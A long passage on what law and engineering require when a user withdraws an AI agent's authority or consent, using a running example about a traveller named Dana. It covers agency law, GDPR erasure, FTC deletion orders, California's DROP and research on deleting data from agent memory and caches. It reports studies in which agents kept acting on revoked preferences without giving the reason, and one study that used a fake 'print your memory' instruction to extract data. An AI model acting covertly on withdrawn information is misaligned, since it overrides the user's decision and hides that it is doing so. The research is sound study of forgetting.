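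Higgins thinks the two decisions cannot be reconciled as general rules, and would apply each to a different type of act. At the time, a person who had become insane could still make a binding contract with someone who did not know about the insanity, but could not conduct a lawsuit without a representative. Buying a ticket means making a contract, so on this view *Drew* is the closer guide for Dana.

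Unlike Dana, who chose to withdraw and could at least tell A, the husband and Toynbee had not changed their minds and could not warn anybody. American law has also moved away from *Yonge*. Under section 3.08 of the Restatement, a principal's incapacity ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice that the incapacity is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. By that rule, Toynbee's solicitors would probably have kept their authority until they learned of his condition, and would have made no false promise.

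### Powers that Dana cannot take back

Some powers survive a withdrawal because they protect someone other than the person who granted them. Suppose Dana borrows £900 for the trip and, in return, gives the lender power to cancel her refundable hotel booking and collect the refund if she misses a payment. Section 3.12 of the Restatement calls this a power given as security. Under section 3.13, it survives Dana's attempt to revoke it, her loss of capacity and her death, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. It ends when she repays the loan. A shareholder can also make a proxy (a power for someone else to vote the shares) irrevocable if legislation allows it.

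A's company couldn't make its permission irrevocable just by writing that into its terms. To be irrevocable, the power has to secure something beyond what a principal ordinarily owes an agent, so the company's hope of earning a commission on Dana's bookings wouldn't be enough.

If software treated every permission as revocable, and Dana's withdrawal revoked everything issued under her name, the lender would lose its security, which is a form of over-revocation. A ledger could avoid this by recording the lender's power separately, with its own condition for ending.

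### What changes when the agent is software

A, C and T are programs. DeMott explains that a program can't be an agent in the legal sense because it can't hold rights or owe duties. The law treats it as its user's instrument, like a typewriter. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the apparent consensus, although some scholars disagree.

Courts therefore look for the people and companies behind the programs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two decisions from 2024. In one, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. By the same reasoning, the airline in Dana's case couldn't deny responsibility for a sale by T. In the other, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers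 using it. The alleged agent was Workday itself, so the companies that run A and C might likewise be Dana's agent and subagent, depending largely on their contracts with her.

If A is only Dana's tool, the relevant law in most of the United States is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Forty-nine states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program used to act "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human is aware of it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments extend this to acts of the person's electronic agent.

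This could leave Dana worse off than if A were human. A human assistant who orders a ticket after she says stop has no actual authority, so the airline must show apparent authority to hold her to the purchase. But a program has no beliefs about what Dana wants, so the test for actual authority doesn't fit it. The Act's comments start from the general rule that people are responsible for the results of using their tools. DeMott adds that an unforeseen malfunction doesn't change this. If A places an order at 10:04 despite Dana's instruction, the order may still count as hers.

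Under the Act, the effect of a record depends on the circumstances and on other law, so she could argue that an order placed after her withdrawal was no longer her act, especially if A's company had kept the program running. She could also cite the comments, which anticipated programs that learn and act autonomously and suggested that courts might interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

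Section 10 of the Act lets an individual get out of a mistaken transaction with somebody else's electronic agent if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return what they received and have had no benefit from it. The official comments limit the rule to human errors, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, and leave a program's errors to other rules. The Future of Privacy Forum treats section 10 as a significant exception for people who shop through AI agents, but it wouldn't cover Dana, who made no such error and had changed her mind before the order went through.

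The Act also affects when the airline legally receives her withdrawal. Under section 15, a message is received when it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". In the experiment with disconnected gateways, the receiving program stored the revocation notice while its gateways went on accepting calls. An airline in that position would probably have legally received the withdrawal even though T was still selling tickets. The Act doesn't specify whether receipt counts as notice under agency law.

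When the agent is software, a third party also has one fewer person to claim against. In *Yonge*, the other side had a claim against the solicitors, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that human agents become liable when they exceed their authority. A program has no money and can't be sued, so the airline would need a claim against the company behind C. Blycha and colleagues point out that current agent protocols can show whether a program had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties every agent to an identified person or company.

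An article in Communications of the ACM argues instead for treating sophisticated programs as legal agents, to protect both their users and the people they deal with. This might help Dana, because a principal isn't normally bound by acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. It would help the airline less, because its remaining claim might be against a program that has no money.

Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would keep treating programs as tools and use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve. Ending the relationship is one of the main ways a principal can control a human agent, so a product that can't carry out a withdrawal of permission lacks a control that has long been standard in agency law.

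### Who should pay for the 10:04 ticket

The airline's best argument is that it couldn't have known Dana had withdrawn permission. Desai and Riedl point out that if principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, third parties could never rely on agents. Some principals would also lie about what they had authorised. If the fare fell at 10:10, Dana would have a reason to say she had withdrawn permission at 10:00.

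Courts have often added that a person who makes a loss possible should bear it. In *National Safe Deposit, Savings & Trust Co. v. Hibbs* (1913), a bank's trusted employee took stock certificates and had an innocent broker sell them. The U.S. Supreme Court left the loss with the bank, which had put the employee in a position to take and sell them. Dana chose A and gave it access to her accounts, whereas the airline only sold a ticket.

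But the bank could choose and supervise its employee, whereas Dana may not know that C or T exists. *When Innocent Parties Suffer from Act of Another* criticises the maxim about innocent parties because the decisions that quote it often actually depend on carelessness. Dana told A to stop, and no common agent standard would have passed that message to the airline for her.

The Restatement gives some support to a principal in this position. Under section 2.05, a person who never represented that someone was their agent can still be liable if they carelessly caused a third party to believe it, or knew of the belief and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. Dana did neither if she had no idea that the airline was dealing with C. The airline must also have changed its position to its detriment, and it has lost very little if it can cancel the booking at 10:06 and resell the seat.

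Protecting every seller that lacks notice would also reward sellers for being hard to reach. The airline decides whether T checks a credential's status before a sale and whether it accepts revocation notices, and it can spread the cost of occasional mistakes over many tickets. UNIDROIT's "ought to have known" test could address this problem if courts applied it to an airline that skipped an available check. Dana's case would be weaker if A had shown her a list of the companies it was using, with a button to notify them all, and she hadn't pressed it.

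## What data protection law requires once consent is withdrawn

A's company still holds notes on Dana's mail and an adapter it trained on transcripts of A's work. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) determines what the company must do with them. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. As in agency law, the companies behind A, C, E and T bear the duties, not the programs.

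### From withdrawal to erasure

Ending A's authority to act for Dana doesn't necessarily end her consent to the use of her data. Consent is one of six legal grounds on which a controller may use personal data. The others include carrying out a contract with the person, obeying a legal duty, and pursuing a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't outweigh. A's company might read Dana's mail under its contract to arrange her trip, and ask for separate consent before training a model on the transcripts. If Dana wants the company to stop both reading her mail and training on the transcripts, she should tell it so.

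Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. If Dana agreed to training by tapping a switch, the company can't make her write a letter to withdraw. Her withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of her data unlawful, so any training the company had finished by 10:00 remains lawful if her consent was valid. But storing data also counts as "processing" under the GDPR, so the company needs a legal ground other than her consent to keep a transcript after 10:00.

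If there is no such ground, Article 17(1)(b) requires the company to erase the data "without undue delay". The company normally has a month to tell Dana what it has done. But another ground will often cover part of the data. Tax law may oblige the company to keep a record of her payments, and Article 17 also lets it keep what it needs for legal claims. If the airline sues over the 10:04 ticket, the log that shows when Dana's message arrived would be important evidence.

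This exception would be easy to abuse if a company could switch grounds after a withdrawal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, ruled out such a switch in its 2020 guidelines on consent. If a company tells people that it uses their data based on their consent, it has to stop when they withdraw it. So A's company can't tell Dana at 10:05 that the training was based on its legitimate interest all along.

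The company could have relied on legitimate interest instead of consent from the start. Dana would then have no consent to withdraw, but she could object under Article 21. The company would have to stop processing her data unless it could show compelling grounds that override her interests.

### Who else has to act

Article 17(2) applies if the controller made the data public. If A had posted Dana's itinerary on an open web page, its company would have to take "reasonable steps" to tell other controllers using the itinerary that she wants them to erase their links and copies. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

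Article 19 requires the company to tell each recipient it sent the data to about the erasure, "unless this proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". The company must also tell Dana who the recipients are if she asks. In January 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that people who ask for access to their data are normally entitled to the recipients' names. Dana could therefore find out about C and E even though she has never dealt with either.

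A recipient's duties depend on its role. A processor uses data on a controller's behalf and must follow the controller's instructions. The cloud company that stores A's notes is probably a processor. It can't keep the notes for itself, it must impose the same duties on any subcontractor, and it must delete or return the notes when its service ends. If it used them to train its own model, it would count as a controller for that training under the GDPR.

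An independent controller, such as the airline, has to examine its own legal grounds for processing the data. Notice from A's company doesn't by itself oblige the airline to erase everything, because the airline may need Dana's name to honour a ticket she is keeping.

| Company | Likely role | After Dana withdraws consent |
|---|---|---|
| A's company | Controller | Erases what it has no other ground to keep, and tells recipients |
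| The cloud company with A's notes | Processor | Deletes them when A's company says so |
| C's company | Controller, if it decides how to use travellers' data | Checks its own grounds |
| The airline | Controller | Keeps what it needs for tickets and tax |
| The company that copied the adapter | Controller, if the adapter contains personal data | Needs a ground of its own |

A delegation graph doesn't show these roles. The arrow from A to C would look the same whether C's company merely carried out orders or built its own profiles of travellers.

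### The directory entry that came back

The CJEU's *Proximus NV v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2022) deals with a withdrawal that had to pass through several companies. Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, publishes telephone directories. Other phone companies regularly send it their subscribers' names, addresses and numbers, and Proximus passes them on to another directory publisher. Each subscriber's record contains a code, NNNNN if Proximus may publish the details and XXXXX if it may not.

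On 13 January 2019, a customer of the phone company Telenet asked Proximus to leave him out of its own directories and everyone else's. Proximus changed his record. On 31 January, Telenet sent a routine update that contained new details for him and did not mark them as confidential. Proximus's system loaded the update automatically, which restored his entry.

He noticed the entry in August and asked again for its removal. Proximus removed it that day and asked Google to delete the links to it. Proximus told him that it had informed other publishers through its monthly updates, but later said it did not know their internal procedures. He complained to the Belgian data protection authority, which fined Proximus €20,000 in July 2020.

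Proximus appealed, arguing that Belgian law let it publish the details of anyone who hadn't opted out, so there had been no consent to withdraw. The Belgian court referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled that publication required consent. A request to leave the directories withdraws that consent and is a request for erasure, even if the publisher carries it out by changing a code.

Proximus also had to inform the publishers it had supplied that consent had been withdrawn. It had to inform Telenet, which had sent it the data, so that Telenet would correct its list. Each company that receives such a notice must forward it to the other controllers to which it has sent the data. The authority could also order Proximus to take reasonable steps to inform search engines, which was not a large task because Google handled at least 90% of searches in Belgium.

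The CJEU also held that one consent can cover several publishers that use the data for the same purpose, even if the subscriber does not know all their names when he gives it. He can then withdraw that consent by contacting any one of them. If he had to find every publisher himself, withdrawing consent would be harder than giving it, which Article 7(3) forbids.

Suppose Dana gave A's company a single consent to use her travel preferences for booking trips, and the companies behind C and E rely on it. Under the CJEU's reasoning, she could withdraw it by telling only E's company. That company would have to inform A's company, which would inform C's. The message would travel up the chain of delegation and then down another branch, whereas Chen and Su's proposed revocation request covers only the named agent and the sub-agents below it.

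The ruling applies to companies that rely on a single consent for a single purpose. If Dana consented separately to model training, she wouldn't withdraw that consent by telling a hotel company that she no longer wants trips.

### Making a withdrawal last

Proximus did what the subscriber asked on 13 January, but the change lasted only 18 days. It had recorded his withdrawal in data that Telenet's files updated, so the next file overwrote the withdrawal. Keeping whichever record was newer would not have prevented this, because the file was newer than the withdrawal even though the subscriber had made no new decision.

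Access-control research distinguishes between deleting a permission and blocking it with a denial, and Proximus needed the denial. It had to record the withdrawal separately, where no import could overwrite it, and check every incoming file against that record. Only fresh consent from the subscriber should have lifted the block. A's company has the same problem if it deletes Dana's traveller profile and C's company sends the profile back in a weekly file.

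A's company has to keep some information about Dana to recognise her name in that file. The company needs very little, and it could justify keeping it as a way to carry out her withdrawal, even though this can seem to defeat the purpose of erasure. It shouldn't use the record for anything else.

### Models trained without a valid ground

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) considers what happens to a model if its developer had no legal ground for using personal data to train it. Ireland's data protection authority had asked for guidance that all the national authorities could follow. The Opinion describes three scenarios:

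| Who uses the model | Does it retain personal data? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained it | Yes | The authority decides case by case whether later use is unlawful too |
| Another company | Yes | The authority considers whether that company properly checked how the model was made |
| Either company | No, because the developer made it anonymous | Later use of the model is not affected |

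If Dana had never agreed to training, A's company would be in the first scenario and the company that copied the adapter would be in the second. The second company couldn't plead ignorance if an authority had already ruled publicly against A's company. It would have to check more carefully when its use of the adapter posed a greater risk to people like Dana. In the third scenario, a company has to prove that the model is anonymous, and the authority can still penalise the original training.

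An authority that finds an infringement can issue a fine, temporarily restrict the use of the data, or order the company to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, so the authority considers the risks to people, the seriousness of the infringement, the amount of data, the cost, and alternatives such as retraining. An order to discard an adapter should be easier to justify than an order to destroy a base model, because a replacement adapter costs far less to train.

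This part of the Opinion covers only models that a developer trained without a valid ground, but Dana's case may be different. Suppose she gave valid consent in the spring, A's company trained the adapter in the summer, and she withdrew consent at 10:00 this morning. The company could argue that the adapter is the product of lawful training, which Article 7(3) protects. Dana could reply that Article 7(3) protects only what the company did before 10:00, and that the company is still storing and using the adapter.

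Dana's argument is stronger if the adapter contains her personal data. Storing it would then be processing, and the CJEU held in *Proximus* that processing becomes unlawful once consent is withdrawn and no other legal ground remains. Article 17(1)(b) would therefore apply to the adapter as it does to the transcripts. If the adapter contains no personal data, the company has nothing in it to erase.

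### Whether weights contain personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that trained language models don't contain personal data. A language model stores numbers that describe how fragments of text relate to one another, and has no entry for a particular person that somebody could look up. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the authority's view that a trained model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals".

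Storing a language model therefore isn't processing, according to the summary of the paper in Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*. People can still ask for access, correction or deletion, but only for an AI system's inputs and outputs. Dana could complain if A revealed her frequent-flyer number to another customer, but she couldn't demand that the company delete the adapter.

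Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) take the opposite view in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. They argue that all large language models memorise some of their training data, so a model trained on personal data memorises personal data, and its developer still has duties under the GDPR after training ends. Memorisation is well documented. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, including one person's name, email address, phone number and postal address.

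But a model that memorises a little of its training data may not have memorised anything about Dana. Nolte and colleagues accept that the portion may be very small. Their argument shows that a model may contain somebody's personal data, which is a reason to test it, but it doesn't establish whose.

The EDPB takes a position between the two. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and storing it as numbers doesn't change its legal status if somebody can get it out. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it directly, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The authority judging this must consider all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models fail this test by design, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice.

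The Swiss law firm VISCHER also thinks the answer depends on the circumstances. Because it takes a prompt to get the information out, the firm asks whether anyone using a given application is reasonably likely to type that prompt. On this approach, an adapter could contain personal data in one company's hands but not in another's. The CJEU's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* gives this some support, as it held that data with names replaced by codes isn't always personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people.

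Hamburg's argument seems more persuasive for a base model trained on much of the public web than for A's adapter. A's company trained it on a small collection of transcripts, which may repeat the same details about Dana many times, and repetition makes text easier for a model to memorise. The company also has the transcripts, so it knows exactly which prompts to try to extract those details.

Courts have considered in copyright cases whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and that lyrics held in a model's parameters count as copies. That same month the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of the photographs used to train it. The courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, and neither decided what counts as personal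 data. Still, the Munich judgment makes it harder to argue that a model's parameters can never hold the content of its training data.

Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* says that companies using a model made by others would have to investigate whether its training complied with the GDPR if personal data could be extracted from it. That would take considerable effort, and a company that downloads an adapter may have no access to the training records.

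### Proposed changes to EU law

A company that relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for training doesn't need consent. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from using this basis to train models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Users could object beforehand.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write this ground for AI into the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In the proposal's introductory text, quoted in WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda*, the Commission accepts that personal data "may in some instances be retained" in a model, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view.

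The national governments agreed on their version on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new Article 88bis would let companies develop and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest. They would still have to weigh that interest against people's own, and people could object. The privacy group noyb disputes how much protection would remain, arguing in *AI* (2026) that AI companies' commercial interests would generally prevail and that the listed safeguards would apply even if Article 88bis didn't mention them.

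If this becomes law, more companies may train without asking for consent, and Dana would more often have to object to training than withdraw consent. The form of the right to object would then matter a great deal. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, noted that the Commission's introductory text mentioned an unconditional right to object. PPC Land reports that they called this stronger than the ordinary right under Article 21 and recommended adding it to that article.

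The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which might have put more models outside the GDPR. The two regulators opposed this, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments kept the existing definition.

Another proposed rule covers sensitive data, such as health records, that a model has retained. The Commission's draft, as the Council of European Dentists (2026) quotes it, would require a company that finds such data in a training dataset or a model to remove it, unless removal takes disproportionate effort. In the governments' version, according to KIberblick, a company that can't technically delete the data would have to keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the Commission's exception would let sensitive data stay in AI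 systems.

None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the EU institutions must agree on a text.

### Model deletion orders in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that gives people a right to withdraw consent and have their data erased. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has made several companies delete models as well as data.

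Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on, although it was on by default for most users. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face embeddings of users who hadn't expressly consented, and any models or algorithms it had developed using users' biometric information.

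In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC said they had collected children's data without proper notice to parents or parental consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a face recognition system that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Its 2023 settlement banned it from using such systems for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected, along with any models or algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received this material to delete it.

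These orders are stricter than the EDPB's approach in that they cover models developed even partly from the data, so a company can't keep a model by arguing that most of its training data was lawful. But each order binds only the company that settled, and each followed an alleged breach of the law. Like the EDPB's Opinion, they therefore leave open what happens to a model trained with valid consent that is later withdrawn.

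A 2023 case against Amazon came closer to a withdrawal of consent. Parents had asked the company to delete their children's recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant. According to the complaint, Amazon deleted recordings but kept written transcripts of some of them. Amazon paid $25 million, and the order barred it from creating or improving its products with voice data that users had asked it to delete.

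### Health records and reliance

The federal health privacy rule, known as HIPAA after the statute behind it, applies to most doctors, hospitals and health insurers. When one of them needs a patient's signed authorisation to disclose a record, the patient can revoke it in writing, except to the extent that the organisation "has taken action in reliance thereon".

Suppose a clinic sends A details of Dana's back injury so that A can book a suitable seat. Once the clinic receives her revocation, it must stop sending records under that authorisation, but it doesn't have to retrieve those it has already sent. The company that runs a travel assistant usually isn't covered by HIPAA, so HIPAA may no longer protect the records the company has received. The authorisation form must warn patients of this.

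The exception for actions already taken in reliance on a patient's authorisation can extend to later use of the data. Under guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, medical researchers may continue to use information they already have if they need it to preserve the integrity of a study, for example to account for a patient's departure. They can't collect more under the revoked authorisation. A hospital that had finished training a model might also argue that it had relied on the patient's authorisation, but it is less clear whether each later use of the model would count as an action already taken.

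The GDPR has no equivalent exception. Dana's withdrawal doesn't make the controller's earlier use of her data unlawful, but the controller can't keep the data afterwards just because it had relied on her consent.

### California's deletion system

California has tried to solve the problem of finding everyone who holds a person's data. Its Delete Act covers data brokers, which sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, runs a free service called DROP that sends a single deletion request to every registered broker. According to the advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, more than 500 brokers are registered, and over 300,000 Californians had signed up for DROP by the start of August 2026.

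Brokers have had to process the requests since 1 August. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers* page, they must download the deletion lists at least once every 45 days, match them against their own records and report what they did with each request. Before matching, they convert their records into hashes, which are codes that are hard to turn back into the original details. JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* gives an overall limit of 90 days for acting on a request. If a broker can't resolve a request, it must at least stop selling that person's information.

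The system also guards against the failure in *Proximus*. Brokers must keep suppression lists so that they don't collect or sell a deleted person's information again. According to Kaamel, a compliance company, they must also delete any new information they obtain about that person at least every 45 days. In *Proximus*, the Belgian subscriber's entry stayed in the directories for more than six months before he noticed it.

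It is too early to judge how well this works. Clym, which sells compliance software, reports that only about 30% of brokers were processing requests in the first week. The rest may still have been complying with the law, since they had 45 days to make their first download. CalPrivacy will review the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026). Independent audits begin in 2028.

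Brokers must also disclose whether they shared data with developers of generative AI in the past year. CalPrivacy's advisory *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns of a $200 fine for each day that incorrect information stays in the registry, even if the broker made an honest mistake. A Californian could learn from the disclosure that a broker shared data with AI developers, but a DROP request goes to brokers and wouldn't require a developer to change its model.

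DROP wouldn't help Dana against A's company, because she deals with the company directly. If she lived in California, she could send it a deletion request under the state's general privacy law. The company would then have to notify everyone it had sold or shared her information with, unless this took disproportionate effort, an exception much like the one in Article 19. Since January 2025, that law has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". California has therefore rejected Hamburg's view by statute, at least for models that can reproduce such information.

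### Which duties reach derived artifacts

| Rule | Original data | Notes, summaries and embeddings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 17(1)(b) | Erase, unless another ground remains | Erase, if they are about an identifiable person | Erase only if it contains personal data |
| The three FTC settlements | Delete the data listed | Everalbum had to delete face embeddings | Delete |
| HIPAA revocation | No new disclosures, but no duty to erase | No duty to erase | No duty to erase |
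| California's DROP | Brokers delete | Brokers delete inferences about the person | No explicit duty for developers who bought the data |

Under the GDPR, a company can't avoid erasing personal data by rewriting it. If A has noted that Dana prefers aisle seats because of her back, the note is her personal data even if the original message has been deleted. In 2017 the CJEU held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, in a case about an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. People can't read an embedding of the note, but the EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. As long as the embedding can be traced to Dana's note, A's company should treat it as her personal data.

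Dana's right covers only information about her. If A also noted that her sister is allergic to nuts, that is her sister's data, and Dana's consent was never a ground for keeping it. The sister has her own right to ask for it to be erased, but she may not know that A exists. A's company would do better to delete the note when Dana leaves than to wait for a request the sister will probably never make.

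For the copied adapter, the duty to inform others may matter as much as the duty to erase. The EDPB notes that Article 19 can require a model's developer to notify a company that uses it. If A's company licensed the adapter to the other company, it knows whom to notify. If it put the adapter on a public website, it may be unable to identify everyone who downloaded it. If the adapter contains Dana's personal data, Article 17(2) would then require reasonable steps to inform them, such as a notice on the download page.

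## Removing withdrawn data from agent memory and caches

If Dana has a right to erasure, A's company has to find everything it must erase. Suppose that at 9:15 A opened a message from Dana's clinic, which said that she has a slipped disc and should stand up often during flights. A wrote a summary of the morning's mail and a separate fact about her injury. It then used the summary to update her profile, and sent C a short instruction. The message, or something made from it, can remain in nine places:

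| Place | What it contains | What deletion means there |
|---|---|---|
| A's context window | The whole message | Rebuild the context without it |
| Summary | "Dana has a slipped disc and needs to stand up often" | Write it again from the other messages |
| Extracted fact | "Dana has a back injury" | Delete it |
| Profile entry | "Always book aisle seats" | Delete it, or write it again from other evidence |
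| Embedding | Numbers that represent the fact | Remove it from the search index and erase it from the disk |
| Prompt cache | Numbers the model computed as it read | Discard everything from the message onwards |
| C's copy | "Aisle seat, back injury" | C's company deletes it and anything C made from it |
| Free database pages | Text of rows that the database has deleted | Overwrite it, or destroy the key that decrypts it |
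| 9:45 backup | Earlier copies of the stored items | Destroy the key, or wait for the backup to expire |

The profile entry mentions neither the clinic nor the injury, so a search for "slipped disc" would miss it.

### Deleting only the original

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often a deleted secret could be recovered from a derived copy. They hid made-up codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in long chat histories and had a model condense each history into key facts. Then they deleted the codes and questioned the agent, sometimes with a fake instruction to print its memory. When they deleted a code only from the original chat, they could still recover it in 21% of cases with Google's Gemma 3 and 22% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. With Gemma, the rate was the same when they deleted nothing, and it was that low because the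 key facts had left out most of the codes.

Three ways of treating the derived copies each brought the rate down to zero: rewriting the key facts from the cleaned chat, deleting the code from every copy, or replacing it everywhere with a redaction marker. The choice of method mattered less than whether the copy was treated at all. But this part of the study used only 50 chat histories. It counted only exact repetitions of a code, so it would have missed a model that turned "slipped disc" into "back trouble", and it did not look for traces in embeddings or caches.

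*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) examines the paraphrases and clues that remain after data is deleted. In one example, a user tells a model that they live in Paris, and later replies draw on that. Deleting the two messages that mention Paris leaves two later replies that still reveal the location. Ohrimenko found the same problem in Google's Gemini after deleting individual prompts. ChatGPT repeated a fact right after a user asked it to forget that fact. In Microsoft's Copilot, a fact deleted from the list of saved memories came back because it was still in the chat history. These are single examples, but the companies acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports.

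A short context window doesn't solve the problem. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model had access to only the last five messages. By the eighth message, the first had dropped out of the window, but the eighth still drew on it indirectly through the fourth.

Ohrimenko also gave two small OpenAI models a set of personal facts, asked them to forget one, and then asked about it. With the whole conversation still in context, GPT-4.1-nano answered 96% of these questions correctly and GPT-5-nano 98.5%. In a test with facts about fictional authors, GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget rose from 89% to 95%, possibly because the request to forget a fact repeated it.

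Products built to manage an agent's memory do little better. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 135 requests to forget a fact, made in simulated conversations. They ran each product with two or three language models. To pass, a system had to store the fact, then stop revealing it even under trick questions, keep unrelated memories, and still be able to learn similar facts. No system passed on more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed on none. Several had no way to act on a request and stored it like any other message. With one model, a system called LangMem deleted too much, including a street address the user had not asked it to forget.

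This is a strict test, since a single wrong answer fails the whole request, but the partial results were also poor. No system scored above 36% for resisting trick questions. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the most common approach to forgetting is to give old memories less weight over time, which makes them harder to retrieve but doesn't delete them.

### Rebuilding a running context

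If Dana has dismissed A, its company can discard A's whole context. C can't discard its whole context because it is still working for Omar. Suppose C has been arranging both trips in one long session, and the instruction about Dana's back arrived partway through.

Deleting the instruction from the transcript would leave in place the prompt cache and C's later plans and replies, which may have drawn on the instruction. The prompt cache stores numbers that the language model computes for each token as it reads, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again before every reply. Each token's numbers depend on all the text before it. If C read about Omar's hotel after it read about Dana's back injury, the stored numbers for Omar's hotel may carry traces of the injury.

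In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to remove a piece of information from a running agent. When they cut only the information's own section out of the cache, agents still revealed it in up to 93% of test sessions. The agents also acted less like an agent that had never seen the information than they did when nothing was deleted. Deleting the record from long-term memory had no effect on the running session. When told to forget the information, the agent withheld it on some questions, but at least one of six follow-up questions always brought it out. Asking what the agent had been told to forget was often enough.

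An agent can also keep using information without mentioning it. In another test, an agent learned that the user wanted to avoid one of two similar providers. The researchers then revoked that preference and had the agent choose between the two. An agent that had never known about the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. Agents that had only lost the memory record, or had only been told to forget, avoided it every time and never gave the reason. A search of their replies for the deleted words would have found nothing. C might likewise keep choosing aisle seats for Dana without mentioning her back.

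Yao and colleagues' solution is to return the agent to its state just before the information arrived and replay everything after that point without it. The earlier part of the cache is safe to keep because the model computed it before it saw the information. If a session has T steps and the information arrived at step τ, the number of steps to replay is

```
T − τ + 1
```

In a 100-step session where the instruction arrived at step 80, that is 21 steps. Yao and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee the right result with fewer, unless it can show which later steps the information did not affect. In their tests, replayed agents matched agents restarted from scratch on every measure, and the software recomputed an average of 133 tokens instead of 1,235. However, the tests used short sessions and small models.

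The replay must not book a seat twice, so the software reuses recorded results or simulates any action with consequences. The replay can't undo a booking C has already made. It also repeats what people wrote later in the session, even if they would have written something else had C never mentioned Dana's back.

### What remains on the disk

Many databases store embeddings in a graph that links each one to its nearest neighbours, and searches follow these links. Removing an embedding would break some of the links, so the software often just marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of the 5,000 embeddings in a ChromaDB database, then recovered all 500 by reading its files directly. The type of FAISS index they tested didn't support deletion. Another product, Weaviate, took up more disk space after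 the deletions, which suggests that it also kept the data, although the researchers couldn't extract it.

Software can turn an embedding back into approximate text. An existing program recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from 98 deleted records about real people. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, so the danger depends partly on how closely the text resembles the program's training data. The attack also requires access to the raw files, which a thief or a dishonest employee might have. Embeddings from a backup gave equally good reconstructions.

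A deleted embedding can also affect ordinary searches, because they still pass through it to reach other results. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) therefore counts a record as erased only if searches return what they would have returned if the index had never contained it.

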